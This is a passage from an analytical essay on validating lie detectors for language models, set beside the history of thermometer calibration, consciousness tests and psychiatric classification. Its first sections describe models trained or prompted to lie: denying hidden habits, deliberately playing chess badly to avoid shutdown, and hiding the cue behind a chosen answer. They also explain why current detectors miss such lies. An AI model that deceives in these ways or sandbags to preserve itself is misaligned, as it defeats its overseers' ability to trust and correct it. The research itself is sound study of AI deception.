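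The researchers then trained 13 models to lie about hidden habits, such as inventing citations or deliberately failing mathematics questions asked in English. These models discuss the habit in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. Besides the original probe, the researchers tried one that reads a model's activations when it answers "did you lie in the last message?" For a third detector, they asked the model 50 unrelated questions and looked for a pattern in how likely it was to answer yes or no.

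| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

With an AUROC of 0.75, the original probe still tended to score the trained lies higher than honest answers. But its threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary chat, was wrong for these models. A developer testing a suspect model would face the same problem, because they would have no labelled lies from that model to help them choose a better threshold.

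Cooney and colleagues also prompted an ordinary model to hide its knowledge of the user's sex, as some of the trained models did. The original probe was at chance on this model too, so it couldn't detect this kind of lie whether the model was prompted or trained to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so the training probably caused its lower score on the trained one.

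A language model that read the trained models' reasoning scored highest, at 0.82. But the researchers had kept only transcripts in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which favours a detector that reads the reasoning. They point out that this circularity is hard to avoid, because proving that a model believes something other than what it says is a form of lie detection.

### Twelve ways to make a model lie

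In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) considered whether earlier detectors had failed because they were trained on artificial lies, such as sentences researchers had written for the model. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings, mostly lies the models had produced themselves.

In one setting, researchers told the model in a prompt that it would be shut down and deleted if its chess rating exceeded 1,200, and the model then chose a worse move. In another, they gave the model worked examples with each correct answer marked by a star, then put the star on a wrong answer. The model chose that answer and justified the choice without mentioning the star. In other settings, models spoke for a company after a product recall, denied abilities they had, or adopted a user's mistaken opinion.

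To label the answers, the researchers first asked each question twice and looked for contradictions, as MASK does. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates with access to the correct answers and other records, and changed about 25% of the labels. The changes were concentrated in the settings about agreeing with users, where many of the apparent lies were probably random changes of answer.

Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models, rather than training probes, to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie. They trained on half of the lie types and tested on both halves. On the types included in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the others, it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely above what the same models achieved when simply asked, without fine-tuning. Neither longer training nor combining more datasets closed the gap.

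Detection transferred between some kinds of lie but not others. A detector trained on models that denied being able to make pictures out of text characters also caught models that played chess badly on purpose, another case of pretending to lack an ability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not detect lies told while playing a role. The apparent similarity between settings predicted transfer better than the researchers' own categories of lie.

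Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. If the star determined the choice and a separate process made up the justification, the model never represented a deception and so can't report one. Asking models about "the AI in this conversation" did work better than asking whether they themselves had lied, which fits this explanation, but the same result could come from a model that is playing a role and won't break character. The other two explanations cast doubt on the labels, because some of the lies may have been reflexes, or the pressure may have changed what the model believed. A detector trained on such labels might learn only to recognise agreement with the user or a change of context.

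### A judge that may share the detectors' mistakes

The best result in the study came from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, without any fine-tuning. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked whether a transcript contained a lie. Capable models might already have a general understanding of lying that fine-tuning on narrow examples fails to improve. But the score may be inflated, because GPT-5 set the labels and two language models may misjudge the same transcripts.

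GPT-5's instructions and several of the detector prompts begin with the same description of "a careful adjudicator" and use the same definitions of lying. GPT-5 is also instructed not to infer intent and to count a statement as a lie if it conflicts with the available evidence. A detector of contradictions could therefore score well against GPT-5's labels, even where a person would see an honest mistake.

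The researchers chose GPT-5 after comparing five models with a human annotator. Their percentages imply that GPT-5 agreed with her on 53 of 65 transcripts, or 82%. If she was always right and GPT-5's errors were equally common among lies and honest answers, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.82 against GPT-5's labels, because it would not repeat GPT-5's mistakes. A score of 0.98 would mean that Qwen repeated most of them.

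That calculation suggests a problem but does not prove one. The sample of 65 transcripts is small and may have been harder than average, and the annotator may have been wrong about some of them. GPT-5 also saw records that the detectors did not, and one of the prompts contained no definitions of lying. People who had seen neither model's verdicts could settle the matter by labeling a random sample of the test transcripts. Checking only the cases where GPT-5 and Qwen disagreed would miss every mistake they had in common.

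Shared errors are a poor explanation for why the fine-tuned detectors failed on unfamiliar types of lie. GPT-5 reviewed the labels for all the types, so a detector that had learned general patterns in GPT-5's reviewing decisions should have done better on the unfamiliar ones too.

### Honest cases that look like lies

A test also needs honest cases that share as much as possible with the lies. Each one can expose a different wrong detector.

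| Honest case | Detector that would wrongly flag it |
|---|---|
| A short story that the user asked for | Invented content |
| A false answer that the model believes | Factual error |
| An explanation of how a famous fraud worked | Talk about lying |
| A true denial | Denials |
| A true answer despite pressure to lie | Pressure |

Cooney and colleagues included true denials. They asked the models that hid their knowledge of the user's sex whether they knew the user's age or hair colour, which the models did not know. A detector that reacted to any claim of ignorance would have flagged these true denials as well as the false ones about the user's sex.

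A detector that mistakes stories for lies can raise many false alarms in ordinary use. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which ten are lies and 500 are stories. The detector catches nine of the lies, but it also flags half of the stories and 1% of the remaining answers. It would flag about 354 answers, of which 250 would be stories and only nine would be lies. Someone who had measured false alarms only on factual questions would have expected about 100 false alarms, not 345.

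The opposite control tests a detector on deception that contains no falsehood. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false.

### Changing the feature

Even a probe that passed all of these tests might be detecting a feature that plays no part in lying. Levinstein and Herrmann give the analogy of a man whose uncle always predicts the stock market wrongly. The man can make accurate forecasts by reversing his uncle's tips, but his uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or use them when buying shares. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's requirement that the model must itself use the pattern the probe has found.

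Researchers can test whether the direction a probe has learned affects a model's honesty by shifting the model's activations along that direction while it answers. They replace an activation h with h + αw, where w is the direction and α sets the size and sign of the shift. Moustafa and colleagues cite an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues shifted activations along directions associated with truth and substantially improved a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Those directions therefore influenced the answers, but the result does not prove that they represent truth, because making a model more cautious might also stop it from repeating misconceptions.

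A more specific prediction would be a better test. Moving the activations away from "lying" should make a model reveal a fact it is hiding. The change should not correct an honest mistake, because the model has no better answer to give, or stop the model from writing fiction. A random change of the same size should have none of these effects. If the intervention has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may represent the lie in several places and the researchers may have changed only one.

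### Interpreting success and failure

A detector that recognises many unfamiliar kinds of lie can't be relying only on features specific to the kinds it was trained on, but it could still be relying on something other than lying that all the kinds share. Many of the settings used by Hopkins and colleagues produce lies by putting the model under pressure, so a detector that responds to pressure rather than lying might transfer well. Success would be more convincing if the honest answers came from the same pressured prompts and some of the lies involved no pressure.

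A detector's failure on a new kind of lie is harder to interpret, because the labels may be wrong. Cooney and colleagues used a model to check the answer key for one Liars' Bench setting, and its output disagreed with the supposedly correct answer for 34% of the labelled lies. If a third of the "lies" in a test were honest answers and every other label was right, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.83. Testing the same detector on cases where the truth is on record, such as the paired denials of Hollinsworth and colleagues, would help show whether wrong labels caused the failure.

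A detector may also fail because it is too limited. If one method fails on the same transcripts where another succeeds, the labels can't fully explain the failure. This happened with the two probes tested on models told to hide the user's sex. If people confirmed the labels, Qwen's high score would support the same conclusion about the fine-tuned detectors.

Models may represent different kinds of deception differently. Smith and colleagues warn that reflexive and strategic deception may have little in common internally, so even a perfect detector of strategic deception might miss the reflexive kind. Natarajan and colleagues found that for each of their ten datasets, at least one probe designed for a particular kind of deception outperformed the general probe. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.69 to 0.80, but they chose from 23 candidates using the test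 results, which exaggerates the gain. The evidence so far is consistent with several kinds of deception inside a model, or with a single kind that current probes detect badly.

Natarajan and colleagues recommend that developers decide which kinds of deception worry them most and build a probe for each. This is reasonable if an auditor will follow up every alarm. Cooney and colleagues agree that a detector of something only correlated with lying could be useful in this way, but they consider current methods far from good enough to support confident claims about what a model believes. Specialised probes would also offer little protection against kinds of lie that nobody had thought to train them on.

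## Revising the test and the concept together

When a detector fails on a new kind of lie, the detector may be poor, the labels may be wrong, or "lying" may refer to several different things. Most of the tests described so far can help correct only the detector. Scientists who studied heat corrected their instruments, their judgements and their concept of temperature, although they started with only the sense of touch.

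### How thermometers came to overrule touch

Thermoscopes, the first instruments for comparing temperatures, showed a liquid moving up or down a tube with no numerical scale. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang traces how experimenters came to trust them. Michel retells the early part of that history in *Calibration in Consciousness Science*.

Experimenters first compared the thermoscope with their own sense of touch. Things that felt hotter usually moved the liquid further. They knew that touch could be mistaken but had no reason to think it was wrong most of the time, so the agreement gave the instrument a little of touch's credibility.

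Touch also gives contradictory results. If you hold one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cold to the first hand and hot to the second. The water can't have two temperatures, so we know without a thermometer that touch must be wrong here. A thermoscope settles at the same level whether it was in the warm water or the cold before. It did as well as touch where touch was reliable and better where touch gave contradictory results, which was a good reason to trust the thermoscope when the two differed. Gänger (2025), in *38°C*, quotes a Brazilian physician who by 1870 was warning colleagues that a hand on the skin was no longer enough to judge a fever.

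The early comparisons with touch could not have separated temperature from the speed at which an object draws heat from the hand. A metal railing feels colder than a wooden one beside it, although both are at air temperature. A detector of heat flow would have agreed with touch better than a thermometer does, so experimenters who only wanted agreement with touch would have chosen the wrong instrument.

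Putting numbers on the scale was harder. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Chang's book, quotes Edmond Halley's 1693 complaint that every workman graduated thermometers by his own standard. Fixed points such as the freezing and boiling of water gave makers a common standard, provided that water freezes and boils at constant temperatures. Even then, thermometers with different liquids disagreed between the fixed points, as these figures from the NYU slides show.

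| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

To find out which liquid expands evenly, one would have to plot its volume against the true temperature, which only a thermometer could supply. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault avoided this problem by using a weaker test. He required thermometers of one type to agree with one another in the same situation, even when he varied details such as the glass or the density of the air inside. Air thermometers met this requirement better than their rivals. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) calls such agreement a minimal condition for treating something as a measurable quantity, and adds that there was never a final proof.

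Regnault's requirement could rule an instrument out but could not show that it was right. Identical water thermometers would agree with one another, but their readings would fall as the temperature rose from 0 to 4°C, because water shrinks slightly over that range. Regnault also did not show that air expands evenly, and according to the NYU slides he tested it only up to about 340°C. Researchers estimated furnace temperatures from cooling times or measured them with air thermometers made of gold or platinum. Each method had its own flaw, and the best evidence for them was that they agreed with one another.

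Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Each round starts from the previous imperfect measure and corrects it. It worked for temperature because touch was roughly right in ordinary cases and because the rule that a body has one temperature exposed errors without anyone knowing the true value. Experimenters also had many materials, whose errors differed. Most importantly, a single quantity made all of them expand.

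### The case against calibrating introspection

Michel distinguishes two ways of checking a procedure. In concordance calibration, researchers compare its results with those of a different procedure for the same property, as experimenters did with touch and the thermoscope. In model calibration, they work out how the procedure operates and predict how each source of error would affect its output.

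His example of model calibration is the caesium clock, which keeps time by a frequency of microwave radiation that caesium atoms absorb. Collisions between the atoms shift this frequency slightly. If the shift is proportional to the density of the atoms, physicists can run the clock at one density and then at twice that density, obtaining frequencies r₁ and r₂. The frequency without collisions is then 2r₁ − r₂, which they can calculate without a better clock.

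The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine doubts that concordance calibration can work for consciousness. In a typical experiment, a volunteer says what shape flashed on a screen and then whether they saw it or guessed. Irvine argues that if such reports are the only way to learn about experience, researchers have nothing to compare them with, so any decision about which reports to correct is arbitrary.

The obvious candidate for a second method is performance on the task. Psychologists often measure it as

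d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose one person says "yes" on 84% of trials with a picture and 16% without one. Their d′ is 1 − (−1), or 2. A more cautious person says "yes" on 50% and 2.3% of these trials, so their d′ is 0 − (−2), which is also 2. They are equally good at detecting the picture, but the cautious person reports it much less often.

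However, many researchers do not accept performance as a measure of consciousness, because of blindsight. People with blindsight have damage to the visual part of the brain and say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they guess better than chance about what is there. Irvine also thinks that using performance as the standard would make reports pointless, because researchers who trust a report only when it matches performance might as well measure performance alone.

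Model calibration seems no easier, because nobody has a model of introspection comparable to the physicists' model of the clock. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has called introspection "a cognitive confluence of crazy spaghetti". Memory, mood, expectation and the wording of the question may all affect a report. Irvine expects these effects to vary between tasks and between people.

### Two inaccurate procedures

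Michel replies that Irvine's argument would also have ruled out the thermometer, since experimenters calibrated it against a procedure they knew to be inaccurate. He proposes two principles that can do for consciousness what common sense about hot and cold did for temperature:

1. Seeing something better makes it more likely that one is conscious of it.
2. People can usually tell whether they are conscious of something.

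Neither principle has to be true in every case. Suppose a volunteer presses a button each time a large picture of a squirrel appears on a screen for three seconds. Almost everyone would accept that d′ indicates consciousness in this task, and that it is a better indicator than how fast the volunteer's fingernails grow. A reporting procedure that agrees with d′ in such easy cases gains some credibility. Michel concludes that if the procedure also classes blindsight as unconscious, in line with the second principle, it is more accurate than d′.

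He also answers Schwitzgebel. Researchers have to model only the errors that push most people in the same direction, not every influence on a report. One such error is that people tend to become more cautious about saying "yes" as a stimulus gets harder to see. Random slips mostly cancel out over many trials, and biases that differ randomly between people mostly cancel out over many volunteers, just as the average of many faulty rulers can be nearly right.

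Stephen Fleming and Ray Dolan modelled an error of this kind in 2010. Some researchers ask volunteers to bet on their answers and treat a high bet as a sign that the volunteer consciously saw the stimulus. But people may bet low because they dislike losing. Suppose the choice is between £5 and 50p, and a person gives losses λ times as much weight as gains. If p is the probability that they are right, they should choose the high bet when

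5p − 5λ(1 − p) > 0.5p − 0.5λ(1 − p), which means p > λ / (1 + λ).

If people weigh losses and gains equally (λ = 1), they bet high whenever they are more than 50% sure. If losses weigh twice as much (λ = 2), they bet high only when they are more than 67% sure, so someone who is 60% sure bets low and the researcher records that they did not see the stimulus. Fleming and Dolan used a fuller model, in which loss aversion mattered more when the stakes were higher. Their volunteers' bets matched the model's predictions for loss-averse people. Researchers later designed bets without losses.

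This corrected the bets as a measure of confidence, without anyone knowing what the volunteers experienced. But a person with blindsight who learned that their guesses were usually right could bet high on something they had not consciously seen. The calibration therefore could not distinguish a detector of consciousness from a detector of confidence.

### Whether the principles beg the question

Michel can use his principles without begging the question against Irvine. She holds that preferring one procedure to another is arbitrary, and he needs only to show that some preferences have better support than others. He does not claim that anyone has finished the calibration.

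They do beg the question in the dispute over blindsight. Phillips thinks that people with blindsight have dim conscious vision and are cautious about reporting it, like the person above who says "yes" on only half the trials. Michel and Hakwan Lau have defended the usual view against him. For Phillips, the second principle fails in blindsight, so he can't accept it as a reason to distrust performance.

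Blindsight also differs from the buckets of water because performance and report conflict with each other, but neither is internally inconsistent. Touch gave two incompatible readings of the same water, so it was wrong by its own standard. A closer parallel to the buckets would be a person who reports seeing a stimulus on one rating scale and denies seeing it on another. Researchers do compare scales in this way, and can show that a scale distorts reports without first deciding whether reports or performance matter more.

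Phillips's argument about access also applies here. Performance and report both involve access to the stimulus, so Michel's method can improve detectors of whatever the two have in common, but it can't show whether that is experience or access.

### Using a theory to support a test

Unlike common sense, a theory of consciousness might identify the process that makes a brain state conscious. We could then test for that process. Researchers have defended several tests in this way. In the global effect test, a patient hears the same short pattern of sounds repeatedly, then a different pattern. The patient passes if the brain's late P3b response registers the change. Defenders of the test appeal to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain has to broadcast information widely for the change to register.

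But the theory needs support too. Suppose one theory identifies consciousness with broadcasting and another identifies it with local processing in sensory areas. Supporters of each devise a test and try it on newborn babies. The babies fail the broadcasting test and pass the sensory one. The first group concludes that newborns are unconscious and the second that they are conscious, as their theories predicted. Both theories seem to have gained support, although they can't both be right.

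Bayne and colleagues consider two approaches. Researchers could test theories of consciousness only on consensus cases, people whose consciousness nobody disputes, but they would still have to justify applying the most successful theory to everyone else. Or they could develop theories and tests together, using each to correct the other.

Even tests on people everyone agrees are conscious have not settled which theory of consciousness is right. In 2025 the Cogitate collaboration published a test of global workspace theory and integrated information theory, whose supporters had agreed in advance on what each theory predicted. The 256 participants were awake and looking at clearly visible pictures. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony between areas at the back of the brain, which the researchers did not find. Global workspace theory predicted a burst of frontal activity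 when a picture disappeared, which they mostly did not find. Each theory also got some predictions right, and neither side abandoned its theory.

McKilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, had already interpreted the preliminary results as a sign that the field was diverging. The theories concern different processes that all exist, such as broadcasting, self-monitoring and the integration of information, so research on each can make progress without revealing which one produces experience. A winning theory might also be hard to apply. For example, information spreads widely through a garden snail's nervous system, but global workspace theory does not specify how much spread would count as a workspace.

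### Testing the tests against one another

Bayne and colleagues prefer the "iterative natural kind strategy". A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is divided, independently of human interests. Gold is the standard example, because anything with atomic number 79 shares a cluster of properties, which lets us infer some of them from others. If consciousness is a natural kind, conscious beings should share an underlying nature, and good tests for it should tend to agree.

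Researchers begin with several tests that agree in healthy adults. They then apply the tests to a neighbouring population, such as patients with brain injuries, see which still agree, and change how much they trust each one. These changes also apply to healthy adults, so a test can lose credibility for them because of how it behaved in patients.

In an invented example, we start 80% confident that each of tests A, B and C tracks consciousness. In every new population, a test that tracks consciousness has a 90% chance of agreeing with most of the others, and a test that does not has a 30% chance. Agreement therefore multiplies the odds that a test tracks consciousness by 3 (0.9 / 0.3), and disagreement divides them by 7 (0.7 / 0.1). In patients, A and B agree and C does not. In infants, A and C agree and B does not. We start 50% confident in test D, a new one designed for infants, and it agrees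 with A and C.

| Test | Healthy adults | After patients | After infants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 92% | 97% |
| B | 80% | 92% | 63% |
| C | 80% | 36% | 63% |
| D | | | 75% |

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example gives each test one level of trust for all populations, although Bayne and colleagues would let that level vary by population.

The result depends heavily on the 30%. If A, C and D all respond to how well areas of the cortex communicate, they will agree whether or not communication amounts to consciousness. The chance of agreement is then 90% either way, so the odds do not change and A should have stayed at 80%. Latent class models have the same weakness, and adding populations removes it only if one of them includes subjects who have consciousness without communication, or communication without consciousness.

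When tests disagree about one patient, the cause may lie in the patient or in a test. Suppose a patient with a 30% prior chance of being conscious imagines tennis on command but shows no sign of following a story. If 40% of conscious patients pass the command test and 50% pass the story test, a conscious patient has a 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, chance of producing this combination. If unconscious patients pass these tests 1% and 5% of the time, their chance is about 1%. The patient is then about 90% likely to be conscious, and the story test probably missed it. But researchers are using this strategy to estimate these same error rates, so a mistaken estimate early on can affect many later verdicts.

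In favourable cases, the strategy could correct people's reports, as thermometers corrected judgements of temperature by touch. McKilliam's example is mental imagery. In people who report it, imagery affects which of two rival pictures they see first, changes the size of their pupils and makes frightening stories more frightening. If someone reported vivid imagery but showed none of these effects, the best explanation might be that the report was wrong.

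Researchers also have to decide when a surprising result counts against the test. Irvine argues that a test based on how animals weigh food against pain is invalid because *C. elegans*, a tiny worm, passes it and is too simple to be conscious. Negro and Mudrik, in *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases*, point out that relying on such intuitions assumes what the tests are meant to discover. They would use intuition only for the clearest cases, such as healthy adults, who are conscious, and shoes, which are not. That seems right, since many people are unsure about worms.

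### Animals and AI systems

Brown, Paul and Birch, in *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, accept the strategy but object to the order it seems to follow. A chart by Bayne and colleagues made most tests look easier to apply to unresponsive patients, and even to AI, than to invertebrates. Brown and colleagues think leaving animals until later would be a serious mistake. Researchers can test animals in many ways, including for learning, weighing rewards against harms, planning, confidence and dream-like sleep. They can also compare many species at different ages, which gives them more chances to see which test results tend to occur together.

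Bayne, Seth and colleagues, in *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy*, reply that the chart did not rank populations by closeness to humans, and that they grouped our close animal relatives with infants and unresponsive patients. They also argue that the animal tests depend on human reports. For example, we associate rapid eye movements in sleep with dreaming only because people have woken up and described dreams.

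Brown and colleagues have the better argument about where to look for disagreement between tests, because abilities that go together in humans are likely to occur separately across a wide range of species. But if three tests of learning agree in bees and a fourth does not, that result alone can't show whether the three are tracking consciousness or a general ability to learn. Researchers still need human cases to connect any of the tests with experience.

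Both groups treat AI systems as a harder case. Brown and colleagues ask whether a language model is closer to us than an octopus because it uses language, or whether the octopus is closer because it has a brain. Bayne and colleagues place AI systems clearly further from healthy adults than infants, patients or our close animal relatives are. They would start with human cases, but they do not require a test to be fully validated in humans and animals before anyone tries it on AI.

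Few existing tests of consciousness transfer well to AI systems. Measures of brain activity do not apply to a computer, and Negro and Mudrik warn that a task humans can perform only consciously may not require consciousness in a different kind of system. One proposal is to remove discussions of consciousness from an AI system's training data and check whether the system begins to speculate about the subject by itself. Patrick Butlin and colleagues instead list features that several theories associate with consciousness and count how many a system has. Researchers disagree about this approach's assumption that the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever carries it out.

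Starting from humans also biases the strategy towards human-like experience. If consciousness in an octopus or a machine had a different nature, tests refined on humans could miss it. Bayne and colleagues reply that there is no evidence yet that consciousness has more than one nature, and that any investigation has to begin with the cases we are sure of. This is a good reason to begin with humans, but the less a system resembles us, the weaker a negative result is as evidence that consciousness is absent.

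### Settling on the wrong answer

McKilliam's main concern is that repeated correction may lead to different answers depending on where it starts. McKilliam uses Chang's comparison with Newton's method for finding where a curve crosses zero. For x² − 4 = 0, each guess x gives a new guess (x + 4/x) / 2, and the guesses approach 2 if the first one is positive and −2 if it is negative.

| Round | Starting from 1 | Starting from −1 |
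|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 2.05 | −2.05 |
| 3 | 2.0006 | −2.0006 |

Both sequences settle quickly, and someone who saw only one could not tell that the other existed. The same could happen in consciousness research. Researchers who trust reports most might settle on broadcasting or self-monitoring, while those who trust performance most might settle on sensory processing. Within each group, the tests would increasingly agree. McKilliam suspects that researchers may agree more than they seem to about starting with reports, but admits that this is speculative.

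If no answer exists, the method may never settle. For x² + 1 = 0, which has no solution among the real numbers, the rule becomes (x − 1/x) / 2. Starting from 2, it gives 0.75, −0.29, 1.57, 0.47 and so on, without converging. Something similar could happen if consciousness or depression is not a natural kind. Each round of research could produce a new definition that is no closer to a natural category than the last. People can make the category stable by agreeing on a definition, but this does not make it a natural kind.

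### Kendler's proposal for psychiatry

Kendler (2009), in *An historical framework for psychiatric nosology*, proposed epistemic iteration for the psychiatric manual because he thought its starting point depended a lot on historical accident. The criteria for schizophrenia in the manual's third and fourth editions gave special weight to symptoms that psychiatrists in Heidelberg had emphasized in the 1930s, such as hearing voices that converse with each other. One of those psychiatrists, Willy Mayer-Gross, fled the Nazis and taught in Britain, where he influenced the designers of a diagnostic interview. Robert Spitzer, impressed by how reliably clinicians could assess the symptoms with that interview, helped bring them into the American criteria.

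Kendler imagines rerunning human history a thousand times from the start of agriculture. Chemists would arrive at the periodic table every time, and doctors would usually identify heart attacks. He doubts that psychiatrists would regularly arrive at generalized anxiety disorder or narcissistic personality disorder.

Kendler's remedy is to change a diagnosis only when convincing evidence shows that the new criteria do better than the old ones on an agreed set of validators. He argues that if every revision is an improvement, the process will eventually reach the truth from any starting point. This claim is too strong, because in Newton's method a sequence can improve at every step and still end at a different answer from a sequence with a different starting point. Kendler accepts part of this objection in a footnote, where he assumes that the present diagnoses are broadly correct and says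 that iteration could not repair a radically mistaken system.

Successive committees also have to give the validators the same weights. Suppose definition A of a disorder predicts outcome better and definition B fits family history better. A committee that cares most about family history replaces A with B, and a later committee that cares most about outcome goes back to A. Each committee has improved the manual by its own standards, but after two revisions the manual is back where it started. Kendler recognises this danger and expects "wobbly iterations" at best, though he thinks small changes of emphasis would slow progress, not prevent it.

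Kendler (2014), in *Toward a limited realism for psychiatric nosology*, makes a more modest claim about what the revisions are approaching. Psychiatrists have abandoned many diagnoses they once thought real, including monomania, neurasthenia and hysteria, and he sees no reason to assume that the current ones are final. He suggests calling a diagnosis more real the better it connects with other findings, such as genetic risks, brain scans and responses to treatment. Committees can check these connections, but a diagnosis of tallness would also meet this standard, even though tallness has no natural boundary.

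Basso (2021) argues in *From measurement to classificatory practice* that psychiatrists can make progress without first deciding whether to define disorders by symptoms or by causes. They can compare different methods of classifying patients with a particular disorder, then revise both the methods and the definition, much as happened with thermometers. This approach needs less agreement than Kendler's proposal, but it still needs methods that are not all trained on the same diagnoses.

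### Telling progress from stability

Growing agreement between tests is weak evidence of progress, because researchers can produce it by discarding the tests that disagree. Suppose 20 tests each classify the same 20 patients by tossing a coin. Of the 190 possible pairs of tests, about one on average will agree on at least 16 patients. Someone who kept that pair and dropped the rest would seem to have two good tests. Trying the pair on new patients would reveal the mistake, because the two tests would agree only about half the time.

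Agreement is better evidence when it comes from different starting points. One group of researchers could begin with reports and another with performance, and each could revise its tests without seeing the other's results. If they reached the same conclusions about blindsight, infants and unresponsive patients, the choice of starting point would matter much less. It would also help if a new kind of test, not used in the revisions, gave the same results.

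A better measure should also explain the mistakes of the one it replaces. Heat flow explains why metal feels colder than wood at the same temperature, and loss aversion explains why volunteers bet low on answers they were fairly sure of. Overruling a report only because it disagrees with the other tests makes the results more consistent but doesn't show that the report was wrong. Researchers should be able to identify what distorted the report and predict when it will happen again.

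Revising the test and the concept together doesn't help if a rival property accompanies the target property in every case researchers study. Dreamers are conscious but unresponsive, so researchers can use them to distinguish consciousness from responsiveness, just as they can use the two railings to distinguish temperature from heat flow. But there is no case that everyone accepts as separating experience from access, so further rounds of revision could produce better detectors of access while researchers believed they were measuring experience.
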